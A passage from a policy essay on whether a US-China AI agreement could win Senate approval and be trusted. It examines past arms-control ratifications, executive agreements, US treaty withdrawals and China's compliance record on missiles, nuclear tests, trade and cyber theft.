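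When the treaty looked likely to fail, 62 senators signed a letter saying they would prefer to delay the vote. But changing the schedule required all 100 senators to agree, and a few conservatives refused. Forty-four Democrats and four Republicans voted for the treaty, 51 senators voted against it, and one Democrat voted "present".

Lott said the treaty was impossible to verify, while Clinton blamed partisan politics. Republicans had both reasons to oppose the treaty, so the vote cannot show which mattered more. The rush probably reduced support for the treaty, but even 62 votes would have been five short of the 67 needed.

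An earlier test ban is better evidence that verification matters. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons. Senators doubted that seismic instruments could measure Soviet tests accurately enough, so they did not vote and called for on-site monitoring instead. Negotiators agreed to such monitoring in 1990, and the Senate then approved the treaty 98–0. Woolf reports that the new negotiations delayed the treaty by nearly 15 years, though both countries pledged to observe the limit in the meantime. Improved relations at the end of the Cold War may partly explain the unanimous vote.

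The United States also kept to the ban on nuclear testing in the treaty that the Senate rejected in 1999. It had stopped testing in 1992, and Clinton continued the moratorium after the vote. George W. Bush, then running for president, opposed the treaty but supported the moratorium. A rival should therefore not assume that the United States will immediately exceed a limit that the Senate rejects, but the rival does lose the legal promise and any inspections that the treaty would have required.

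### How Obama bought New START

New START capped each country's deployed long-range nuclear warheads at 1,550. President Obama signed it in April 2010 and needed at least nine Republican votes for the Senate to approve it. Republican senators looked to Jon Kyl of Arizona for guidance. Kyl had long opposed arms control treaties and wanted to modernize the American nuclear arsenal. The administration contacted him at least 30 times. When Obama submitted the treaty in May, he also promised $80 billion for modernization.

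Republicans then made large gains in the November elections. Obama added $4.1 billion, which brought the total to about $85 billion over ten years. Kyl withdrew his support anyway, saying there was too little time to resolve the remaining issues before the new Congress met. A Senate staff member told the Arms Control Association's magazine that the administration would now have to offer more to get New START approved.

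Obama kept the spending promise and found another Republican, Bob Corker of Tennessee, to endorse the treaty. He also wrote to the Senate that it would not limit American missile defenses, and his officials recruited prominent Republicans from earlier administrations. On December 22 the Senate approved the treaty with 13 Republicans in favor and 26 against, according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 298*. The $85 billion overstates what Obama gave up, since he agreed that the arsenal needed some modernization, though he said the first $80 billion was more than he would otherwise have spent.

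### The ratification premium

Kreps and colleagues use the term "ratification premium" for what dovish presidents give hawks in exchange for their support. They build a model to explain why this exchange happens and why it can win votes even when everyone knows about it.

Each politician in the model judges military spending by

U = (1 − m) + g · m/(m + f).

Here m is the share of the country's resources that goes to the military, and f is the same share for the rival. g measures how much the politician cares about prevailing over the rival, and is high for hawks and low for doves. The first part is what remains for civilian use. The second is the country's share of whatever the two are competing for, such as territory or influence.

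Suppose both countries spend 20% and the rival offers to cut to 5%. A senator with a g of 0.8 would want to spend 15% if the rival made the cut, but would stay at 20% if it cheated. A dovish president with a g of 0.45 would want to spend 10% in either case, so the senator learns nothing from the president's signature about whether the rival can be trusted. A more hawkish president would sign only if the rival seemed likely to comply, so senators could learn something from the signature alone.

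A specialist in the Senate can solve this problem. In the model, the specialist is as well informed as the president and would never accept cuts without compensation if the rival were going to cheat. The president can offer the specialist a concession, usually more spending on weapons that the treaty does not cover. The specialist will demand more to endorse a dangerous treaty than a safe one. Other senators must be able to see the concession. If it is modest, they can infer that the treaty is probably safe, even though they know that the president made it to win the endorsement.

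In the model, a senator who gains politically from defeating the president behaves the same way as a more hawkish senator without that incentive. Polarization therefore raises the premium, especially for Democratic presidents, and some presidents will decide that the treaty is no longer worth it.

Kreps and colleagues test the idea on two pairs of treaties. Nixon's first round of strategic arms agreements, SALT I, passed 88–2 in the Senate. Nixon agreed to invest in a new submarine and the B-1 bomber to satisfy the Joint Chiefs, but his adviser Henry Kissinger later wrote that the administration had planned to invest in both anyway. Carter had to offer Senator Sam Nunn more than even the Pentagon had asked for.

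George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty of 2002 required cuts broadly similar to those in Barack Obama's New START, but it created no inspections of its own and relied on those in START I. The Senate approved it 95–0, though Senator John Kerry called it flimsy. New START had a newly negotiated inspection system, which gave senators more to argue about, and 26 senators voted against it. If the quality of verification had decided these votes, New START should have passed more easily. Republicans' trust in Bush and distrust of Obama seem to have mattered more.

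Four treaties are too few to establish this pattern firmly. Between the last two votes, Russia also invaded Georgia and the two parties moved further apart. Nunn was slightly less hawkish than the theory requires, since his voting record put him just to the left of the senator whose vote Carter needed. SALT II never came to a vote, so nobody knows whether Carter's concessions would have been enough. The general pattern is still plausible because White House memos from 1979 describe the bargaining in much the same terms as the model.

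### What an AI treaty would have in common with these

The nuclear treaties that the Senate approved mostly limited objects that satellites or inspectors could count, such as missiles and launchers. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, argues that AI has no equivalent and that inspectors could not distinguish a compliant research program from one that broke the rules. It recommends that the United States talk to China but sign nothing binding. The objection about inspections is strong against a ban on research but weaker against a limit on large chip clusters, which take up space and draw a lot of power. An agreement that covered only chips would therefore be easier to defend in the Senate than MIRI's full draft, though it would also control less.

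Carter and Obama could offer hawks weapons that their treaties did not limit. A president who wanted to limit AI could offer missiles or ships, but hawks might ask for military AI, which could defeat the purpose of the limits. Kreps and colleagues observe that Moscow does not seem to have objected to the extra spending in either case. In their model, the rival cannot back out in response to such side payments, but Chinese leaders might well back out if the payment were a large military AI program.

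An AI treaty would also attract heavier lobbying. Few interest groups take part in debates over nuclear treaties, and those that do are mostly ideological. Kreps and colleagues contrast this with trade, where affected industries give Congress information and expect something in return. An AI treaty would be more like trade in this respect, so the president would have to satisfy companies as well as hawks, and senators would have experts to consult besides the administration and a few colleagues.

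It is also unclear who would fill the role of Nunn or Corker. In May 2026 Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to senior officials about the national security risks of advanced AI and competition with China, according to his office's *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight* (2026). A useful endorser would probably have to share his concern about those risks, though such concern is far from support for a treaty.

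### Counting to 67

Democrats gained nine Senate seats in the November elections and will hold 56 when the Senate meets in January 2027 (Altimari and Lesniewski, 2026, *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska*). The 56 include two independents who caucus with the party. If all 56 supported an AI treaty and every senator voted, the treaty would also need votes from 11 of the 44 Republicans, or one in four.

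One in three Republicans who voted on New START supported it. If the same share of Republicans in the new Senate supported an AI treaty, it would get 14 Republican votes, which is enough for approval. Only 4 of 54 Republicans supported the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. At that rate, an AI treaty would get three Republican votes and fall eight short.

The Democrats are not a solid bloc either. On September 23, 2026, Chris Van Hollen and 16 other Democratic senators urged President Trump to seek a formal agreement with China on how companies develop, test and use advanced AI. In their letter, they called for talks on how to verify compliance, citing US–Soviet arms control as a precedent, and asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in development, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). Asking him to consider a pause does not commit them to vote for one. Even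 if all 17 sit in the next Senate and would vote for a treaty, it would still be 50 votes short.

Other Democrats have put more emphasis on staying ahead of China. Chuck Schumer, the party's leader in the Senate, was pressing Trump at about the same time to restrict China's access to American chips. In November 2025 the Democrats Chris Coons and Amy Klobuchar joined two Republicans in proposing a resolution on keeping American "primacy" in AI, according to Roll Call's *Senate measure would support limits on AI chip sales to China* (2025). A senator could support both chip controls and a treaty, perhaps because a country with fewer chips has more reason to bargain. But Chinese officials may doubt that a Senate so keen to stay ahead in AI would approve a treaty limiting it.

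Trump would have an easier time getting a treaty through the Senate than a Democratic president would. Each treaty listed by Kreps and colleagues that a Republican president signed had the support of at least 96% of the Democratic senators who voted. If that held, about 54 Democrats would vote for a treaty Trump signed, and he would need 13 Republicans. He has shown no wish to pursue one. A Democrat elected president in 2028 might be more willing, but would face a newly elected Senate and would probably have to make more concessions to win Republican votes.

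## Agreements made without the Senate, and presidents who left them

A president who lacks the 67 Senate votes to approve a treaty can still make an agreement that binds the United States under international law, and most US agreements are made without the Senate. Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* examined 7,966 agreements that the State Department listed as in force at some point between 1982 and 2012. Only 5% were treaties that had gone through the Senate. Avoiding the Senate may make an agreement less credible, though, because a promise that one president makes alone looks easy for the next one to drop.

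### Two routes around the two-thirds rule

Congress usually authorizes a congressional-executive agreement in advance, by passing a law that lets the president negotiate on some subject. More rarely, as Brookings (2020) explains, Congress votes on a finished text. It did so in 1993 with the North American Free Trade Agreement, which the Senate approved by 61 to 38, five votes short of the two-thirds majority a treaty would have needed.

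A sole executive agreement rests on the president's own constitutional powers, such as command of the armed forces. Nyarko cites older estimates that such agreements make up only 5 or 6% of the total.

According to the American Society of International Law's guide *International Agreements and U.S. Law*, the prevailing view is that presidents can use a congressional-executive agreement wherever they could use a treaty. A minority of scholars think the Constitution reserves some or all subjects for the Senate. Lawyers disagree more about how much a president can promise alone.

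International law treats all three forms of agreement as binding, so China would have the same legal claim on the United States whichever one a president used. But the forms differ under US law. Congress can use the bill that approves a congressional-executive agreement to fund it and set criminal penalties for violations. A president acting alone could order the Pentagon to stop training large models, but could not make it a crime for companies to keep training them.

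The congressional route would also require fewer senators. Ending debate on a bill usually takes 60 votes, so if all 56 Democrats in the new Senate supported an AI agreement, they would need four Republicans instead of the 11 they would need for a treaty. But the agreement would also need a majority in the House, which doesn't vote on treaties.

Presidents can avoid Congress altogether by making a promise with no legal force. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023) argue in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* that such promises increasingly overshadow both treaties and executive agreements. The Cato Institute (2026) points out that the law on disclosing agreements to Congress exempts nonbinding deals made under military or intelligence authority, so an understanding about AI between the American and Chinese armed forces might never reach the relevant committees.

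### The arms control precedent

Richard Nixon signed two agreements with the Soviet Union in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty had no end date, and he sent it to the Senate. The Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years while negotiators worked on a longer-lasting one. Nixon sent the Interim Agreement to both houses of Congress, which approved it by joint resolution in September.

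The 1972 Interim Agreement is the main precedent for limiting nuclear weapons by a simple majority vote in Congress. Senators supported it overwhelmingly, so Nixon was not using the House to get around a hostile Senate. They also attached Senator Henry Jackson's demand that no future treaty set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union, so a president who takes this route can still face conditions. When the five-year agreement expired in 1977, both governments said they would keep to its limits while they negotiated SALT II.

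Nixon also had a legal reason to involve Congress. A 1961 law, now 22 U.S.C. § 2573, bars the government from obliging the United States to reduce or limit its "Armed Forces or armaments" except by treaty or with further legislation from Congress. Since 1994 the law has covered only limits that are "militarily significant".

A ban on autonomous weapons would almost certainly count as a limit on armaments, if it were significant enough. A rule that stopped the Pentagon from training or running large models would plausibly count as a limit on the armed forces. A cap on commercial training is harder to classify, because a chatbot that writes software is not an armament in any ordinary sense, even if an army also uses it.

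Another section of the same law requires agencies to inform the secretary of state about certain weapons programs, and separately about technology "with potential military application" that could affect arms control. A president's lawyer could argue that Congress mentions technology separately when it wants to include it, so "armaments" alone does not cover AI. A senator could reply that Congress plainly considered such technology a matter for arms control. The president's reading seems more natural for a cap that applies only to companies. But MIRI's draft agreement has no military exemption, so at least part of it would probably need a treaty or new legislation.

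The law also has gaps. It covers only actions that "obligate" the United States, so it leaves out nonbinding promises. It refers to actions under "this chapter or any other Act", so a president might claim that it doesn't cover an agreement based only on the president's constitutional powers. That would be an aggressive argument, since it would free presidents to limit American weapons by sole executive agreement. But a court might refuse to hear the dispute, and Congress's best response would then be to withhold money.

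### Who may end a treaty

The Constitution has a procedure for making treaties but none for ending them. In December 1978 Jimmy Carter announced that he would recognize the government in Beijing and end the US defense treaty with Taiwan, which the Senate had approved in 1955. He gave the one year's notice the treaty required but did not seek the Senate's consent. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued.

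The Supreme Court dismissed *Goldwater v. Carter* in December 1979 without deciding whether Carter had acted lawfully. Four justices thought the dispute was political and not for judges to decide. A fifth thought the case had come too early because Congress as a whole had not yet confronted the president. Only one justice would have ruled that Carter had the power, on the narrow ground that presidents decide which foreign governments to recognize.

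Presidents have treated the result as permission to withdraw on their own. When 32 members of the House sued George W. Bush for leaving the ABM Treaty, a judge dismissed that case too. Some scholars think a president has less freedom to leave a congressional-executive agreement, because the law that approved it stays in force until Congress repeals it, but the courts have not settled this. Most agreements have an exit clause anyway. Under current practice, a president acting alone could give the twelve months' notice of withdrawal in MIRI's draft, even if 67 senators had voted to join.

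### The exits

The table includes one treaty that expired, because the US president let its limits lapse when Russia had offered to keep them.

| Agreement | US approval | How US participation ended | Time in force for the US | What the other side did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan defense treaty | Senate | Carter left, 1980 | 25 years | Kept unofficial ties and bought US arms |
| ABM Treaty | Senate | Bush left, 2002 | 30 years | Russia renounced START II |
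| Iran nuclear deal | None (nonbinding) | Trump left, 2018 | 2 years | Iran exceeded the limits from 2019 |
| INF Treaty | Senate | Trump left, 2019 | 31 years | Russia offered a moratorium, then dropped it in 2025 |
| Open Skies Treaty | Senate | Trump left, 2020 | 19 years | Russia left in 2021 |
| Paris Agreement | President alone | Trump left, 2020; Biden rejoined, 2021; Trump left, 2026 | 4 years, then 5 | No other country followed the first exit |
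| New START | Senate | Expired, 2026 | 15 years | Russia offered to keep the limits for a year |

Leaving the ABM Treaty seemed to do the United States little harm at first. Russia was complying, but Bush wanted missile defenses against countries such as North Korea. Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake, but signed the Moscow Treaty with Bush five months later. The day after the American exit took effect, Russia renounced START II, a treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads but had never entered into force. In 2018 Putin presented new nuclear weapons designed to get past American defenses and blamed the end of the ABM Treaty. A rival's response to a broken commitment can therefore come long after the president who broke it has left office.

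### The letter to Iran

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on enriching uranium in return for relief from sanctions. Barack Obama treated the deal as a political commitment, not a treaty, and could not have won the 67 Senate votes a treaty needs.

In March 2015, during the nuclear talks with Iran, 47 Republican senators published an open letter to Iran's leaders. Tom Cotton of Arkansas organized it. The senators wrote that without approval from Congress the deal would be only an executive agreement, which the next president could revoke "with the stroke of a pen". They added that Obama would leave office in January 2017, while most of them would remain in the Senate. Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, dismissed the letter as propaganda and replied that revoking the deal would violate international law.

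The senators were right about the politics. Donald Trump left the deal in May 2018, saying its terms were too weak, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Iran waited a year and then began to exceed them. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, far above the deal's 3.67% limit and much closer to weapons grade.

The letter also gave Iran unusually useful information. Forty-seven senators, more than enough to block a treaty, had said publicly that the promise might last less than two years. Opponents of an AI agreement could send a similar letter to Xi Jinping. Even if they were bluffing, Chinese officials would remember that the warning to Iran came true.

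The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026. *Interim US-Iran deal leaves the thorniest issue still to be negotiated* (Lee, 2026) reports that preventing an Iranian bomb was one of Trump's main reasons. The interim deal in June left only 60 days for talks on the nuclear program. Iran would at least have to dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (AP, 2026). Iran would again be giving up something that takes time to rebuild for relief that a president could quickly withdraw. By November, the two countries had settled into a frozen war of rival blockades, according to *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026).

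The 2018 exit alone does not explain the war, because Iran chose to exceed the limits, Joe Biden failed to revive the deal, and Israel had its own reasons to attack. But the exit ended restrictions that were working at the time, and eight years later negotiators were again discussing nuclear limits in exchange for sanctions relief.

### The end of New START

New START was weakening long before it expired. On-site inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to The Republic. Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023 but promised to respect the caps. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* cites a US government finding that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. The caps therefore seem to have mostly held for almost six years without inspections.

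New START allowed one extension of up to five years, which Biden and Putin used in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep the main limits informally for another year. Trump told a reporter that it sounded like a good idea, but the United States never formally answered, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026). When the treaty expired on February 5, 2026, Trump called for a better one. His officials wanted it to cover Russia's shorter-range weapons and China's growing arsenal.

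Russia's foreign minister told parliament six days later that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. China urged Washington to respond positively to the Russian offer but refused to join disarmament talks itself. In August a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue at all (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement set out no steps toward limits (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026), and Putin said it would not force countries to comply (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). But Xi left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate.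 This may be an opening for negotiations, or Xi may only have been polite as the host.

New START shows that a commitment can end without anyone breaking it. If an AI agreement had a fixed term, a reluctant president could simply let it expire. MIRI's draft avoids this problem by having no end date, though critics of the test ban objected to that treaty's unlimited duration.

### Did the Senate's approval help?

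The three arms control treaties that presidents left, the ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties, had lasted between 19 and 31 years, and each had remained in force through at least one change of party in the White House. The Iran deal and the two US periods in the Paris Agreement lasted between two and five years. Trump left both agreements as the first Republican president after Obama, and he left Paris again after succeeding Biden.

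Nyarko measures how long each agreement stayed on the State Department's list and finds the same pattern in a much larger sample. A typical agreement from 1982 had a 50% chance of ending by 2012 if it was an executive agreement and a 15% chance if it was a treaty. If the risk were the same every year, that would be about 2.3% a year for executive agreements and 0.5% for treaties. The gap remains after controlling for the president, subject, partner country and support in the Senate. It also remains after dropping the shortest-lived tenth of executive agreements, in case those were the ones presidents had made alone.

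These figures do not show that sending an AI agreement to the Senate would make it last. Presidents may choose the treaty route for promises they already expect to keep, and a text that can win 67 votes has support in both parties from the start. Nyarko thinks the effort of winning those votes signals commitment. The gap is slightly wider when a president has less support in the Senate, which fits that view, but Nyarko calls this evidence preliminary. The data also end before Trump's exits. Few of the agreements resemble a limit on a rival's most important technology, and Nyarko's "typical" case is a defense agreement with Mexico.

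The Senate's approval of a treaty did little to keep a president from leaving it later. Trump ended two Senate-approved treaties within 16 months, and no senator could stop him. He made most of the exits in the table, so they may reflect him more than American institutions. That would probably not reassure a Chinese negotiator much, because he was elected twice under those institutions and they let him leave.

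### Violations and quiet survivors

Defenders of the American record point out that several exits were responses to cheating. In 2014, five years before Trump left the INF Treaty, the Obama administration accused Russia of testing a missile the treaty banned, and NATO allies later agreed. The United States also complained that Russia was restricting Open Skies flights over some of its territory. An agreement should allow a party to leave after another violates it, and a rival that intends to comply should worry less about such exits.

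This defense works reasonably well for those two treaties, although Trump also wanted missiles that the INF Treaty banned. China, which had never signed the treaty, already had such missiles. The defense does not work for the ABM Treaty, the Iran deal or the Paris Agreement, which presidents left because they disliked the terms.

Most agreements never attract this kind of attention. In Nyarko's data, 80% were still in force when the period ended, including many that had lasted through several presidencies. The 1972 agreement on preventing naval incidents between American and Soviet ships never went to the Senate, and it remained in force after the Soviet Union dissolved. Carter signed a science and technology agreement with China in 1979, and later presidents of both parties renewed it. The Biden administration signed the most recent renewal in December 2024, with a narrower scope, after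 the agreement had lapsed for several months.

These agreements probably last because they cost little and give opponents nothing to campaign against. The AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in 2026 is similar, so it could plausibly survive a change of president without a vote in Congress. A cap on training would cost American companies far more, and a candidate could promise to lift it on the first day in office.

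## How China has kept its international commitments

Unlike the United States, China has seldom formally withdrawn from an agreement. When foreigners accuse it of breaking a promise, Chinese officials usually deny the alleged conduct or say the promise never covered it. Assessments of China's compliance therefore depend heavily on who is judging. In many of the best-known disputes, the accuser is the US government, which has its own reasons to find fault and keeps much of its evidence secret.

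### Missile and nuclear exports

China has never belonged to the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of countries that restrict exports of missiles able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers. In November 1991, Chinese officials told US Secretary of State James Baker that China would observe the group's guidelines if the United States lifted sanctions on two Chinese companies. China confirmed this in writing early in 1992, and the United States lifted the sanctions. By the end of that year, American intelligence agencies were receiving reports that China had shipped M-11 missiles to Pakistan. The agencies later estimated the number at around 30.

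Chinese officials argued that the M-11 fell outside the limit because its range was just under 300 kilometers. But it could carry about 800 kilograms that far, and a lighter warhead farther. In October 1994, after new American sanctions, China accepted that the limit covered any missile "inherently capable" of carrying 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers. In November 2000 it promised not to help any country build missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. Less than a year later, the United States sanctioned another Chinese company for sending missile parts to Pakistan. China published its first detailed rules on missile exports in 2002.

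Only foreign intelligence agencies checked these promises. The missile regime still has no compliance or verification provisions, according to the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025). The United States has also continued to impose sanctions. In 2021 it sanctioned three Chinese entities over goods and technology for missile programs in Iran, North Korea and Syria, according to Rosa Hernández and Quinn (2022), in *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*. Most of the later cases involve parts and materials rather than finished missiles, which is some improvement.

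China's record on nuclear exports improved more. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, but a state-owned company then sold about 5,000 ring magnets, which are parts for uranium centrifuges, to a laboratory in Pakistan that was closed to international inspectors. After American protests, China promised in May 1996 not to help such facilities. The next year it promised not to start any new nuclear projects with Iran, and it dropped a plan to sell Iran a uranium conversion plant. It seems to have largely kept both promises. It built more reactors for Pakistan over American objections, but those are open to inspectors.

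China's nuclear industry stood to gain from this restraint because it wanted American reactor technology, which US law withheld until the president certified that China was not helping other countries build bombs. Evan Medeiros argues in *Reluctant Restraint* (2007) that American pressure and incentives did much to produce China's nonproliferation promises. He found progress slowest on missiles, partly because Chinese officials linked the issue to American arms sales to Taiwan.

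### Nuclear tests and inspections

China exploded 45 nuclear devices between 1964 and July 1996, then announced a moratorium and signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty, but Deep Cuts' *Preserving the moratorium on explosive nuclear weapons tests* explains that both must avoid acts contrary to its object and purpose because they signed it. The paper adds that the treaty bans even tiny explosions if they produce a self-sustaining chain reaction.

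In *Social States* (2008), Iain Johnston argues that Chinese leaders signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty largely to protect their country's image as a responsible power. He treats the decision as hard to explain if China gives up only what it can spare. The United States had carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests, so the ban preserved a large American lead in testing experience, and nobody paid China to accept it. However, China finished a last series of tests before signing, which reduced the sacrifice.

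For almost thirty years, American officials voiced suspicions about small tests but made no direct accusation. Then, on February 6, 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the undersecretary of state for arms control, accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on June 22, 2020. Liang (2026) describes the evidence in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. On the day of the alleged test, the treaty organization's monitoring system recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart. The organization's head, Robert Floyd, said the system can detect explosions of about 500 tons of TNT or more, but both events were far below that and the data were not enough to determine their cause. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR detected a signal from the region of Lop Nur, China's old test site. It said the signal's features were consistent with an explosion but could also have come from an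 earthquake.

DiNanno also accused China of muffling the blast by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Liang reports that in hard rock like that at Lop Nur, this could cut the apparent size of an explosion by a factor of 20 to 40. A 300-ton test might then look like one of 8 to 15 tons. The treaty allows on-site inspections that could resolve such doubts, but only once it enters into force, which requires both countries to ratify it.

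China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless and a pretext for the US to resume testing, as President Trump had said in October 2025 it would. The timing gives some reason for caution. The State Department's compliance report of April 2025, almost five years after the alleged test, identified no new testing issues, though it repeated an older concern about Chinese secrecy. Officials may have put the evidence in the report's classified annexes or analyzed it later. New Paradigms Forum's *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications*, by a former US official who oversaw compliance assessments, finds the claim highly credible. China has not helped its own case. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, from a Polish research institute, notes earlier American complaints that Beijing had blocked the treaty organization's access to its seismic sensors.

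China has very probably kept the ban on large nuclear explosions, which the monitoring system would have detected. The dispute is about tests too small for the system to identify. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Trump administration was pushing for such visits.

China's commitments on civil nuclear plants have caused less trouble. As a recognized nuclear-weapon state, China did not have to accept inspections at these plants, but it agreed to some in the 1980s, as the United States had. The International Atomic Energy Agency chooses plants to inspect from a list that China supplies, and has not reported any diversion of material to weapons. This promise is easy to keep because China can make its bomb material elsewhere. China also used to declare its civil plutonium stock voluntarily each year, but it stopped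 after 2017.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which China joined in 1984, has no inspectors. The State Department believes that China had an offensive biological weapons program from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s. China has filed annual reports under the convention since 1989 without mentioning such a program. The department is also concerned about Chinese military research on toxins. It does not call any of this a violation, a term it reserves for firm findings, and says it lacks the information to tell whether China destroyed what it had. The department's report also finds no breaches by the United States, though in that case the US government is assessing its own conduct.

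### Trade rulings and trade targets

Trade disputes have a more independent judge. If one member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) complains about another, a panel of outside experts rules on the case. A loser that does not change its policy may face higher tariffs from the winner. China joined the WTO in December 2001 and has lost many cases. James Bacchus, Simon Lester and Huan Zhu reviewed 22 completed complaints against it in *Disciplining China's Trade Practices at the WTO* (2018). China took some step to open its market in all but one, and the complaining country had dropped that one.

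China's steps to comply were often small, and some came late. In 2012 a panel ruled against China's treatment of foreign payment-card companies. Eight years later, in a trade deal with Trump, China still promised only to review applications from Visa, Mastercard and American Express, not to license them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026). In 2015 China scrapped export quotas on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, after losing a case over them. In 2025 it restricted several of them again through export licenses, this time citing national security.

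The US Trade Representative (USTR), which negotiates American trade agreements, calls China's compliance record "poor". But in one annual report it attributed the "vast majority" of the harm China does to the country's state-led economy rather than to breaches of WTO rules, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg in *China, not U.S., is pursuing trade decoupling, USTR says*. The latest edition, *2025 Report to Congress on China's WTO Compliance* (2026), still has long sections on industrial plans, state-owned companies and excess capacity, none of which China has to change to carry out a ruling on grain quotas.

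China's commerce ministry now issues its own reports on US compliance with WTO rules. Its 2025 report accused Washington of trade bullying and double standards, according to CGTN's *China issues 2025 report on U.S. WTO compliance* (2025). The ministry has a point about the WTO's courts, at least. The United States began blocking the appointment of judges to the WTO's appeals body in 2017, and since December 2019 the body has had too few judges to hear appeals, so a country that loses a case can file an appeal that goes unheard.

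The Phase One trade deal with Trump had no outside judge. In January 2020, China promised to buy $502.4 billion of American goods and services over two years, $200 billion more than at 2017 levels. It bought $288.8 billion, or 57% of the target, according to *China Bought None Of The Extra $200 Billion Of US Exports* (Bown, 2022). That was $13.6 billion less than two years of purchases at 2017 levels.

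| US exports | Share of target China bought |
|---|---|
| Farm products | 83% |
| Manufactured goods | 59% |
| – cars | 39% |
| – aircraft and parts | 18% |
| Services | 52% |
| Energy | 37% |
| **All covered exports** | **57%** |

The pandemic explains part of the shortfall. Travel, which had made up more than half of American services exports to China, fell by 90% in 2020. Boeing's 737 MAX was grounded for most of that year, and American energy companies had warned that they could not produce enough to meet their target. Bown sees some bad faith on both sides in signing a deal that was close to unrealistic from the start. But China was behind schedule throughout, and its total goods imports rose by 31% in 2021.

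In February 2026 China's commerce ministry claimed to have fully carried out the part of the deal on expanding trade and blamed American export restrictions for undermining the conditions for implementing it, according to GMT8 Press' *The spokesperson for the Ministry of Commerce answered reporters' questions* (2026). Customs figures contradict the first claim. The second has more force, because the United States was restricting sales of advanced technology while it complained about weak exports. In October 2025 USTR's *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation* (2025) announced an investigation into China's implementation of its commitments. The investigation could lead to new tariffs.

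### The promise on commercial hacking

In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets to benefit its companies. Ordinary spying was still allowed, so whether a hack broke the promise depended on its purpose. That could be hard to determine, since a stolen aircraft design could be useful to both an air force and a manufacturer.

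In *Red Line Drawn* (2016), the security company FireEye counted intrusions by 72 groups that it suspected of working from China. The intrusions fell from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016, but much of the drop came before the promise. FireEye dated the decline to mid-2014, soon after the United States had indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking. Xi was also reorganizing the army and attacking corruption, which probably left fewer officers free to steal secrets for private clients. In the weeks before the 2015 summit, the Obama administration let it be known that it was preparing sanctions.

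The improvement did not last. In 2018 the USTR concluded that China was engaged in cyber theft of American trade secrets. That December, US prosecutors charged two men they linked to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, with a hacking campaign against companies in at least a dozen countries. China denied the charges. The prosecutors dated parts of the campaign to 2014, so the theft had apparently continued through the quiet period. The work may have passed from soldiers to more careful civilian hackers, in which case FireEye's count partly reflected how well the hackers hid.

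By then, Trump's trade war had also removed much of what China stood to lose by offending the United States. The episode suggests that the threat of sanctions can change Chinese behavior quickly, but that the change may last only as long as the sanctions are worth avoiding.

### Hong Kong and the South China Sea

In the Joint Declaration, a 1984 treaty with Britain, China promised that Hong Kong would keep its own courts, freedoms and capitalist economy for 50 years after its return in 1997. The treaty created no body to check compliance, but Britain publishes its own assessment every six months. For most of the first two decades, Britain found that China was generally keeping the promise, with a serious exception in 2016 over a bookseller who had apparently been taken to the mainland against his will.

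In 2017 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the Sino-British Joint Declaration was a historical document with no practical significance. After huge protests in 2019, China's legislature imposed a national security law on Hong Kong in June 2020, bypassing the city's own legislature. Britain called this a clear and serious breach of the declaration, and Beijing replied that national security was its own affair. The Party's fear of losing control outweighed both public scrutiny and the interests of the many Hong Kong businesses that had profited from the old arrangement.

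China was even less willing to give way in the South China Sea. In 1996 it had ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which includes a system for settling disputes. When the Philippines used that system, China refused to take part. In July 2016 a tribunal ruled that China's claim to historic rights over most of the sea had no legal basis. China declared the ruling void, saying that the dispute was about sovereignty and sea borders, which the convention does not let a tribunal decide without China's consent. The tribunal had already rejected that argument. Chinese ships have continued to block Filipino boats since the ruling.

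The United States acted similarly in 1986, when it refused to comply with an International Court of Justice ruling against its support for rebels in Nicaragua. Great powers rarely accept court rulings against them on matters they consider vital, and both governments would probably consider advanced AI vital.

### The CFC-11 episode

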